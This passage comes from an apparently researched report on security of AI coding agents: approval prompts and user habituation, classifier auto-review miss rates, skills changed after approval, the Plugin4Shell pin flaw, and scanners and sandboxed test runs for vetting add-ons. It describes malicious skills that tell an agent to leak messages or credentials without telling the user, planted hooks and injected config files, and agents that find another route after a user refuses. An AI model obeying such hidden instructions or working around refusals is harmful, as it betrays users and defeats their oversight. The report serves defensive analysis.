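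The third change is the most effective practical one. A host would prompt for every tool unless its author had labelled it read-only or non-destructive. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose authors gave them one of those labels, so the method depends on accurate labelling. Counting the tools that the first search missed would raise that figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

The drawback is that users would get prompts about 82.6% of the pairs with harmless tools, compared with 32.5% now. The additional prompts would take time to read, and each one probably makes users less careful with the rest.

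### How closely people read prompts

Researchers studied this problem in phones and browsers long before coding agents existed. Studies found that Android users paid limited attention to permissions and often didn't understand them. Work on browser warnings found that people's responses depended on how a warning was presented, and that they paid less attention to it after seeing it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, draw on this research but note that an agent's requests are harder to judge. A phone app asks for something familiar, like the camera. An agent may ask to run a command the model has just written, and the user has to work out what the command does and whether the task needs it.

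Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

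These answers are self-reported and vary with the wording of the question. Elsewhere in the same survey, 70.1% reported paying close attention to permissions. The answers about what makes people check more carefully are more informative. 76.6% said they do so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, while 61.7% would never let an agent access sensitive data. Both positions are sensible, but they conflict when an agent asks to read a settings file that contains a password. A user who judges the request by its type, read-only, will approve it.

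*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code can't make up for a careless approval, because a command that sends a password to an outside address may leave no trace in the code.

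Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu, Wermke and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more. They recruited volunteers and don't claim that the sample represents all developers, so the comparisons within it are more useful than the exact percentages.

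Surveyed developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed, less often approved requests without scrutiny when those requests involved secrets, private data, production settings or destructive commands. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs made them more careful.

### Approval rates and a planted command

Companies that make hosts can see what users do as well as what they say. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is little evidence of whether users read the prompts, since most of the commands are presumably safe and a careful reader would approve them too. To measure attention, researchers need a prompt that the user should refuse.

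Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as research on habituation would predict.

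The testers had less to lose than a developer working on a company's live systems, so 13.6% probably underestimates the share of dangerous commands people catch in their own projects. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes didn't change. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the result to explain why it was replacing prompts with a classifier.

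Users also answer fewer prompts as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which new users auto-approved everything in about 20% of sessions and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports from the same study that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the agent work instead of approving its actions in advance. This works well when an agent takes a poor approach to a coding problem, but nobody could have interrupted the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

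A refusal can be as ambiguous as an approval. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues turned down several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking and took another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route complied with the refusals. A refusal blocks one action, but the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach. For example, a user who refuses to let an agent open a password file hasn't told it to avoid every step that needs the password.

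### What "always allow" covers

Most hosts let users avoid answering the same prompt twice. In Codex, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. For tool servers, users can usually allow a tool once or always allow it.

Always allowing a tool approves much more than the call on the screen. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to answer a product inquiry. The agent asks to search the sales folder for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, always allows the search tool. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's entire home folder. The host doesn't ask again because it recorded only the tool's name, not the folder. If the user has also always allowed the email tool so the agent could reply to the customer, the agent can send private files it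 finds to anyone.

Some hosts apply such a rule only while the agent is working in a particular project, but the tool can still search outside that project.

Rules for shell commands widen in the same way. A user tired of approving Python scripts might allow every command that begins with `python`. Python can start any other program, so the rule amounts to permission to run anything. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% have nearly as broad rules for Python or similar programs, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

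Salerno and colleagues argue that a host that learns from past approvals should not treat a hundred in a row as proof that the user wants it to approve the next request. People click "allow" because they are tired or have a deadline.

### Fewer and better questions

One remedy is to make reusable approvals narrower. Li, Khabra and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that sits between the host and its tool servers and examines each call's details as well as the tool's name. ConLeash describes each call by the data involved, how sensitive that data is, where the output goes, and whether the call reads, changes or deletes anything. For example, when the agent wants to search a sales file for prices, the user can allow searches in that file or in the whole sales folder. Later searches within the chosen limit run without another prompt, but ConLeash prompts the user again if the agent tries to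 search the home folder. Users can also set fixed rules that no later approval can override, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients.

On the researchers' own benchmark of 984 recorded sequences of calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking the user and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded what the user had allowed. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). In a trial with 16 people, 15 preferred it to the usual prompts. Participants also chose "always allow" 3.5 times as often when the permission had a limited scope.

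ConLeash assumes that a tool does what its call suggests. Li, Khabra and colleagues exclude malicious servers, and a narrow permission doesn't prevent a tool's undisclosed side effects.

Letting users write their rules before the agent starts may not protect them any better. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, using their own rules, approval of each action, or automated review. The users' rules blocked fewer of the actions that overstepped the task than either alternative did. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to answer prompts, and people explicitly approved most of the overstepping actions. ConLeash avoids part of this problem by suggesting a scope when the user has a concrete call to judge, but its small trial didn't test whether people choose safe scopes under pressure.

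Users' responses also depend on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in terms users can assess, so they evidently think about it, although many rejections may concern the software's design rather than safety. Developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues mostly wanted agents to check in at consequential points, and 65% wanted to be asked before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts also show whether an action can be undone, so that irreversible ones stand out.

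### Letting a classifier answer

A classifier can handle most of the approval prompts that a user would otherwise answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code does this. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit files inside the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and tool-server calls, go to a language model that allows or blocks them. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking. A slower second pass reviews only the actions the first one flagged, and reduces the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

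The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and injected text on a web page can't reach it directly. But it also lacks information a person might have. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

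When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Codex has a similar feature, in which a second agent answers requests to leave the sandbox that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found another way forward in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. Without the reviewer, it would have asked 720 times.

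Both companies have published how often their classifiers miss actions that they should block.

| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| The testers themselves | The same commands | 86% |
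| Codex | Artificial cases of going beyond the request | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial injected instructions to run code or send out secrets or files | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The most realistic test has only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Tired users make a similar mistake when they treat one approval as covering the next action.

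The classifier has since improved, at least against deliberate attacks. In a pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

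A classifier is clearly safer for someone who would otherwise switch prompts off or approve them without reading. The case is weaker for someone who reads every command, for whom Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier's 17% miss rate is "arguably" a step backwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, because testers misled it into approving commands.

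A lower miss rate may not reduce the total number of accidents. Auto mode lets agents work for hours without stopping, so they take more actions, and some users will give them riskier tasks because the prompts are gone. No published test measures how much these effects offset the lower miss rate.

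## What changes after approval

A person or classifier that approves an add-on can judge only the version that exists at that moment. The author may replace it the next day, and the approval usually carries over to the new version.

### The consent gap

Li and colleagues call this problem the consent gap. The user approves a skill once, based on its description, and the skill can then have the agent read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. In a December 2025 demonstration, security researchers exploited the gap to run real ransomware through a skill. Users of ChatGPT plugins, by contrast, had to switch them on for each conversation.

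The size of the gap depends on the host. In manual mode, Claude Code still prompts the user to approve most shell commands after a skill is installed. But suppose the hypothetical `weekly-report` skill runs its script with `python report.py`, and the user has chosen to always allow that command. If the skill's author rewrites the script, the command stays the same, so the host runs the new version without a prompt.

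The original consent is also more limited than it appears. Red Hat (2026) describes a typical chain in a Claude Code add-on, in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts a tool server. The user "consented to an install" but never agreed to any of these steps separately.

### How an approved skill can change

The simplest change is an edit by the author. According to Pandey and colleagues, authors write skills quickly and revise them in place. The operator of a remote tool server can also replace the code behind a tool without changing the description or anything on the user's machine.

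Many updates arrive automatically. Coding agents can install plugins, which are bundles of skills, scripts and tool servers, from a catalogue called a marketplace. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* lists automatic updates as a marketplace feature. According to Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Claude Code and Codex both update plugins by default. A plugin can also change without getting a new version number. Anthropic explains that if the marketplace is a folder on the user's own machine, Claude Code can read a plugin's files directly from it, and edits take effect at the next session even if the version number stays the same.

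An author can also keep part of a skill outside its folder. If the instructions in `weekly-report` tell the agent to fetch the current formatting rules from a web page, whoever controls that page can change what the agent does without changing the folder. A bundled script can download code in the same way. Someone who reviews the folder will find the address but can't know what it will return later.

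A skill's effects can also outlast the skill. At the start of a session, agents load settings and often memory files, which are notes from earlier sessions. A skill that adds a line to one of these files can influence sessions that don't use the skill. Trent describes malware that adds a hook to Claude Code's settings. A hook is a command that the host runs automatically at a set point, in this case whenever a session starts. Uninstalling the package that brought the malware may leave the hook in place, because the settings file isn't part of the package.

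Models sometimes recognise planted instructions. Pillar Security describes a campaign in which an attacking AI agent targeted popular GitHub projects, including one that used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The attacker replaced the project's AI configuration file with hostile instructions, and Claude Code refused them within 82 seconds. This is only one case, and the refusal depended on the model reading the text. With a hook, the host runs the command itself, so the command may run before the model can refuse it.

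### Dependencies without a fixed version

Most scripts rely on packages of other people's code, called dependencies. If `report.py` needs a charting library and the skill's author doesn't specify a version, the installer normally fetches the newest release, which the author may never have seen. The user may not notice it either, since coding agents install dependencies "without human intervention at each step", as Monperrus (2026) writes in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*.

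Few skill authors prevent this. Of the 2,871 listings that Pandey and colleagues found to declare dependencies, 2,830 (98.6%) have at least one dependency without a fixed version.

Leaving even one dependency's version open is enough for a skill to count as exposed, so a skill that fixes twenty versions and leaves one open counts the same as a skill that fixes none. Leaving a version open can be reasonable, since it is the easiest way to receive security fixes. But for nearly all of these skills, two people who install the same folder a month apart may run different code, and a review of the folder covers only the part that its author wrote.

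### When a trusted package turns hostile

Unpinned versions are most dangerous when an attacker gains control of a package that people already use. Cline, for example, was a legitimate tool when its users chose it, but an attacker later stole its publishing credentials.

Trent recounts a longer attack that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked a session with an AI coding assistant at a software provider. The assistant recommended a poisoned package from PyPI, the public library of Python code, and malware in the package stole access tokens, secrets and source code. The attacker then released a worm, a program that copies itself. It spread across roughly 100 of the provider's internal repositories and poisoned a package in the provider's namespace, which made a second infection possible.

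A careful developer could have inspected the PyPI package before installing it. The later package carried the company's own name, so people who already relied on it had good reason to accept a new release, and nothing they could have checked when they first installed it would have warned them.

Skills are exposed to the same kind of takeover. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that someone hijacked 925 in-use skills by taking over their repositories. AIR puts the number of affected agents at 134,000. The company sells products for vetting add-ons, so it gains from alarming figures, but the method is plausible because a host that tracks a repository will keep tracking it after the owner changes.

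### What a pin proves

The usual defence is to pin an add-on to one exact version. The strictest pins use a hash, a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file or folder. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and with a sound hash function it is impractical to create other contents that have the same hash. Git, which most programmers use to store their code, identifies each saved snapshot, or commit, by a 40-character hash.

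Looser references leave more room for change:

| What the reference names | What the next installation fetches |
|---|---|
| A package, without a version | Normally the newest release |
| A branch | The newest commit on that line of development |
| A tag, such as "v2" | Whichever commit the owner currently attaches to the tag |
| An exact version number | That release, provided the registry doesn't let authors replace it |
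| A commit hash | The same files as before, provided the host checks them |

A matching hash proves that the contents haven't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that they were safe then. If a user had pinned one of the malicious ClawHub skills, the pin would have preserved the malware. A pinned plugin also keeps any accidental security flaw, even a known one, until someone updates the pin.

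The proof covers only what was hashed. With `weekly-report` pinned to a commit, `report.py` can't change, but the installer may still fetch a new release of the charting library, and the web page with the formatting rules can still change. To cover the library, the author would also have to pin it and every package it depends on.

Pinning a plugin to an exact commit in a marketplace's catalogue protects users if the plugin's author changes the code, but the marketplace owner can still change the pin. Red Hat warned in August 2026 that updates to Claude Code plugins carry no pin or hash, so anyone who reinstalls gets whatever is on the default branch. Anthropic's documentation does describe an optional field for an exact commit, which the marketplace owner fills in for each plugin. According to Anthropic, users can pin the marketplace itself only to a branch or tag.

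### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR disclosed that four of the most widely used coding agents had not been enforcing these pins properly. It named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

Pinning a plugin to a commit is meant to ensure that the host installs only that commit. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that GitHub's documentation for Copilot describes a pinned installation as immune to later changes in the repository's branches. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit, but none checked that the files they received belonged to it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the host would still report that it had successfully installed the pinned commit.

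Automatic updates made this worse, because a harmless plugin could be swapped after installation without any action by the user. Even an honest marketplace couldn't fully prevent the swap, since it only writes the pin, and the host has to act on it. The small repair described in *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) is for the host to compare what it has fetched with the pin and stop if they differ.

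AIR found the flaw in May, told all four makers in June and published on 17 September. Their responses varied:

| Host | Status in late September 2026 | What the maker had made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry about the check |
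| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it | A move of consumer users to Antigravity CLI |

Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June, and Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI. Digital Matters, citing The Hacker News, reports that none of the four had published a security advisory as of 18 September. A Claude Code user who reads release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to update quickly.

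The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline is the number that ran the faulty software, not the number attacked. An attacker also needed control of a plugin's repository, through a stolen account, a change of ownership or a dishonest author. But pins exist to protect users in those situations, and organisations that reviewed every plugin and pinned the reviewed commit were relying on a check that their hosts didn't perform.

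### Asking again when something changes

A host could close part of the consent gap by tying each approval to an add-on's contents instead of its name. It would record a hash of every file when the user approves the add-on, recompute the hashes before each use, and require a new approval if any differed.

This would catch edits to instructions, scripts and stored tool descriptions. It would also catch a swapped plugin of the Plugin4Shell kind if the user had approved the original, because the files would differ even though the pin stayed the same. Canyon Road, a vendor of containment software for agents, lists another flaw this check addresses. Check Point, a security company, reported in August 2025 that an attacker could alter a tool server's configuration after the user had approved it, and the altered version then ran every time the user opened the project. If the host also hashed its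 own settings and memory files, it could flag a new hook before running it.

Some changes would still go undetected, because hashes of local files stay the same when a remote server's operator replaces the server's code or a web page returns new instructions. Asking for approval again also wouldn't help with an add-on that was hostile from the start.

The main drawback of requiring approval for each update is that users see more prompts. Someone with 20 add-ons that each change twice a month would get about nine more a week, most of them for harmless edits. Users already approve nearly every prompt, and they catch fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulate. An update is also harder to judge than a single command, because the user has to work out what the code changes will do. Users who put off the decision stay on the old version, with any security flaws that the update would have fixed.

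A host could reduce the number of prompts by asking only when an update adds a capability. The user would get a prompt if a new version of `weekly-report` began reading their SSH keys, but not if it only corrected a spelling mistake. However, this rule would miss an update that sent the skill's token to an attacker's server, because the skill's capabilities would stay the same.

An organisation can instead have one person review each update for everybody. Anthropic lets administrators require a particular marketplace on every machine, so a reviewer could read the changes to a plugin once and then move the pin for all staff. Other employees get no extra prompts, provided their hosts verify the pin. Waiting for the review also gives outsiders time to discover a hostile release, though it leaves everyone exposed for longer when the update fixes a flaw attackers already know about.

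## Checking a skill or tool server before installing it

A reviewer can read an add-on's files, check whether its capabilities match its stated purpose, run a scanner on it, or try it in a sandbox with fake credentials. Each method finds problems that the others miss, and a harmful add-on can still pass all four.

### Reading every file

Reading a skill's files takes only a text editor and would expose most of the malicious skills found so far. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for scanners, includes 703 malicious skills collected from public ClawHub repositories. Of these, 607 (86%) rely on a fake prerequisite, the trick also used in the ClawHub campaign. An unexplained download in the setup steps is therefore the most useful warning sign. This sign may become less reliable, because the collection mostly reflects a few large campaigns.

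The instructions in SKILL.md need as close a reading as the scripts. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 632 security problems in 157 malicious skills and found 84% of the problems in that file. One email skill included an instruction to copy messages to an outside address without asking the user or mentioning it. A person who opens the file will notice that instruction, which an agent may otherwise obey.

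Reassuring text is not evidence that a skill is safe. In the same study, one publisher published 85 skills that impersonated different brands. All of them promised never to transmit the user's credentials but installed code from an attacker's server.

Long files are harder to check. Liu and colleagues found a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three lines added to the original 484. The new lines were instructions to run a backup script, which uploaded the user's files. Comparing the copy with the original would reveal the change immediately, but someone with only the copy might see nothing odd about a backup step.

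One person can read ten skills before installing them but can't read a whole registry. The registry skills.sh now lists more than a million skills, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand, mostly from ClawHub, but the team didn't have time to review everything else its detectors had flagged.

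A user can read the source code of a local tool server in the same way, but may be able to read only the tool descriptions of a remote server.

### Comparing capabilities with the purpose

After listing what the files can do, a reader can check which of those capabilities the tool's purpose requires. ClawHub's *Permission Creep Scanner*, itself a skill, gives the example of a skill that corrects the indentation in Python files. The job requires reading and writing one file, but the sample code also opens a file of secrets, takes an API key from the environment and sends the key to an outside address. The indentation feature works, so a user who only tried out the skill would be satisfied.

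This comparison is less useful when the purpose is broad. Liu and colleagues describe a workflow automation skill that searched folders of keys, collected credentials and sent them to a supposed analytics service. Many legitimate automation tools also need credentials and a network connection. The comparison also can't catch the dishonest email skill if the list contains only "sends email", because an email skill is expected to send email.

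The reviewer therefore needs details as well as a list of capabilities. For a skill that reads a token and uploads a report, Pandey and colleagues suggest checking how sensitive the report is, what the token permits, and whether the user has authorised the destination.

Skills that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup skill that copies private keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. Both do what they claim, but an agent that uses one after the other could publish the keys. The researchers found two risky combinations among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub projects. Such cases may be rare, but a reviewer who looks at one skill at a time will miss them.

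### How far scanners agree

Scanners automate parts of this work, and ClawHub uses three of them. VirusTotal checks files against about 70 antivirus engines and lists of known bad addresses. A static analysis program searches code and text for dangerous patterns. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to assess whether the instructions and declared capabilities give the agent too much authority.

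In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared the results for 67,453 skills, using the latest public version of each as of 31 May 2026.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| One | 29,153 | 43.2% |
| Two | 5,979 | 8.9% |
| All three | 468 | 0.7% |

Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both.

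These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills, compared with about 8% for VirusTotal and 7% for static analysis. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, their overlap would have been only 13%. It did flag 79% of them, so their results are related. Still, every pair agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with no pair scoring above 0.082 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

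Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. Among the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector only 7%. Among the 25,504 rated suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. SkillSpector often flags skills for broad access rather than bad intent. For example, it gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that openly copies meeting notes using the user's existing login, but ClawHub rated that skill clean.

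ClawHub's ratings can't show which scanner is right. A language model produced them, and the scanners' results were part of its input.

### How often scanners are right

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two people review 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanner results. The reviewers judged whether each skill raised a definite concern that warranted human review, which is a broader test than whether the skill was malicious. Xiong and Zhang describe the third scanner only as based on a language model.

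| Scanner | Share of skills needing review that it flagged | Share of its flags that reviewers upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

An estimated 24% of the skills that none of the scanners flagged still needed review. This estimate applies to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so the rate for the whole registry may differ.

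Wu and colleagues compared declared and actual capabilities across OpenClaw's registry. They also tested three detection methods on 906 skills, 404 of them malicious. The first method applied fixed rules, and the second had a language model read each skill once. The third gave the same model the results of the structured comparison and automatically flagged any skill where it had found a serious enough threat. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a method catches.

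| Method | Recall, all 404 malicious skills | Recall, 44 real malicious skills | False alarms among 502 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.35 | 0.39 | 18.1% |
| Single model reading | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.6% |
| Structured comparison | 0.93 | 0.64 | 2.2% |

The overall recall of 0.93 is a misleading guide to performance on real malware, because the researchers generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves, using methods from two published benchmarks. Structured comparison caught 28 of the 44 real ones, twice as many as the single reading. With so few samples, its true recall on skills like these could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.75. The same method caught 38 of the 44 when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.6.

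Newer scanners score higher on other tests. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner caught 95.9% of the positive cases in a 556-case benchmark and falsely flagged 4.2% of the negative ones. In the popular GitHub projects, three analysts upheld 53 of its 59 findings about individual skills, so its flags were usually right. This doesn't measure how many problems it missed.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 16 are malicious, the share Liu and colleagues confirmed. At the real-malware recall in the table, structured comparison would catch about 10 of them and also flag about 220 harmless skills. If 330 were malicious, the share in Pandey and colleagues' scan, about half of the flagged skills would be malicious.

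A scanner can reduce this problem by flagging very few items. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged only 620 skills in a large collection from seven registries, and manual review confirmed that 400 of them were malicious. Its flags are therefore worth investigating, but the review covered only flagged skills, so it can't show how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

All these tests were of skills. There is less evidence on tool servers, but when Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested existing security scanners, the scanners missed most of the tools with inaccurate descriptions.

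### A test run with fake credentials

In a test run, the reviewer lets an agent use the skill in an isolated sandbox that contains fake passwords and keys, and records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. If a fake password or key appears in the outgoing traffic, the reviewer has direct evidence that the session can leak a secret. The reviewer still has to consider where it was sent, as with the token in `weekly-report`.

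For a study presented at the USENIX Security 2026 conference, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. They used pattern searches and a language model to select 4,287 suspicious ones, then test-ran each in a container with fake API and SSH keys. They tried three to five different inputs per skill, with a limit of 60 seconds.

Of these skills, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending out a fake key or contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers independently examined the recordings and the code, and confirmed that 157 of the skills were malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for security testing. The recordings alone would therefore have given mostly false alarms.

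The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them, which supports the judgment that they were malicious. The paper's reported precision of 99.6% is weaker support, because the malicious skills in that test came from the 157 already confirmed. Wu and colleagues later managed to retrieve 56 of the 157 for their benchmark, but dropped 12 as possibly mislabelled because neither a test run nor a reading found malicious behaviour. Some of the 12 may have been mislabelled from the start, and others may have changed after they were labelled. Wu and colleagues note that the malicious line in another of the 157 has disappeared from its repository.

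A reviewer can test a local tool server the same way, by starting it in the sandbox and calling its tools with invented data. With a remote server, the sandbox records the data sent and received, but not what the server's operator does with it.

### Why one run is a lower bound

A test run can prove that a skill does something, but it can't rule out behavior that the test didn't trigger. A script may act only on a certain date, on a company's live server, or after several sessions. Instructions for handling spreadsheets may have no effect until a user supplies one.

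Liu and colleagues examined 413 skills, a random tenth of the candidates they hadn't confirmed. They judged that 93% contained triggers that hadn't fired within the 60 seconds, and that another 2% were attacks needing more than one session. If the 93% held for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, roughly 25 times the number confirmed. That seems too high, since the original search flagged even ordinary code, such as reading an API key from an environment variable. The 157 confirmed skills are clearly a minimum, but the true number is unknown.

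The same limit applies to ordinary capabilities. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of shell commands in the files of half their 6,309 listings, but recorded shell use in the test runs of only 518, or one in twelve. Running a skill several times with varied requests would reveal more of what it can do, but never all of it.

### Why a control run is needed

A test run records some actions that the agent might take even without the skill. When asked to produce a report, for example, it may list the folder, read environment variables and start a shell. To find out what the skill adds, the reviewer has to run the same agent on the same task in the same sandbox without the skill, and compare the recordings.

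Pandey and colleagues compared runs with and without the skill installed for a small group of listings. Shell use and environment access appeared in every control run, so seeing either with the skill installed revealed nothing about the skill.

The researchers had no control run for most of their listings, so they discarded any program or tool that appeared in at least half of all listings, assuming it belonged to the agent. This removes the programs and tools the agent uses most often but leaves those it uses occasionally, and it could also remove some that many skills really use.

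Even the 518 cases of shell use may therefore come from the agent. The recordings also show environment reads for exactly 518 listings, and the researchers used a different model to read the files of 518 listings. The matching numbers suggest that one batch with a different set-up produced all these recordings, although the paper doesn't say so.

Models also vary from run to run, so a single difference between two recordings may be chance, and it is better to run each version several times. Fake credentials make the comparison easier, because a harmless task gives an agent little reason to send a planted key to a stranger.

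### What reading and running each find

Despite these weaknesses, test runs add to what reading finds. Pandey and colleagues flagged 3,339 listings for risk, meaning dangerous access rather than malice. The two methods agreed on only 978 (29%) of them.

Reading the files revealed unvetted third-party components in 703 listings, compared with one for the test runs, because a risky dependency is visible in the text even if it causes no problem during a run. The test runs revealed effects that spread beyond the component that caused them in more listings than reading did (730 compared with 526).

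Some of the disagreement may have other causes. Claude models read the files, while a Gemini model judged nearly all the recordings, and two models can use different thresholds for "risky". Some of the flags that came only from test runs may also reflect the agent's own behaviour.

Running the listings helped much less with detecting malice. Reading them flagged 303 as threats and running them flagged 44, but both methods flagged only 11 of the same listings. Pandey and colleagues caution that the runs reported just three kinds of threat, two of which were already known for false positives. Liu and colleagues got more from test runs because they used them to investigate skills already under suspicion, and then had people check the results. That order also makes sense for a company with limited time, although it would miss a skill whose files look harmless.

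### What no check of the text can settle

Better scanners will miss fewer problems, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can do. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can examine the code of every other program and correctly decide whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none has.

No scanner can always determine whether a script would ever send a file over the network. If one could, someone could write a script that performs a calculation and sends the file only when the calculation ends. Scanning that script would show whether the calculation ever ends, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every calculation.

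Rice's theorem implies that a scanner that must label every possible script safe or unsafe will get some wrong. Scanning is still useful, because a scanner can be right about most scripts, and a short script that prints one file is easy to check. A scanner can also avoid wrong verdicts by returning "unknown" when it can't decide.

Written instructions pose another problem because their effect depends on the model that follows them and the host it runs on. Told to "send the logs to support", one model might email a short summary, while another might upload the whole folder, including a settings file with a password. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the same faults caused far more failures with one model than with another. Xiong and Zhang point out that the same skill text can also carry different capabilities in different deployments, since the host determines which tools the agent has.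 A test run is therefore most informative with the model and host the user plans to use, and it may need repeating when either changes.

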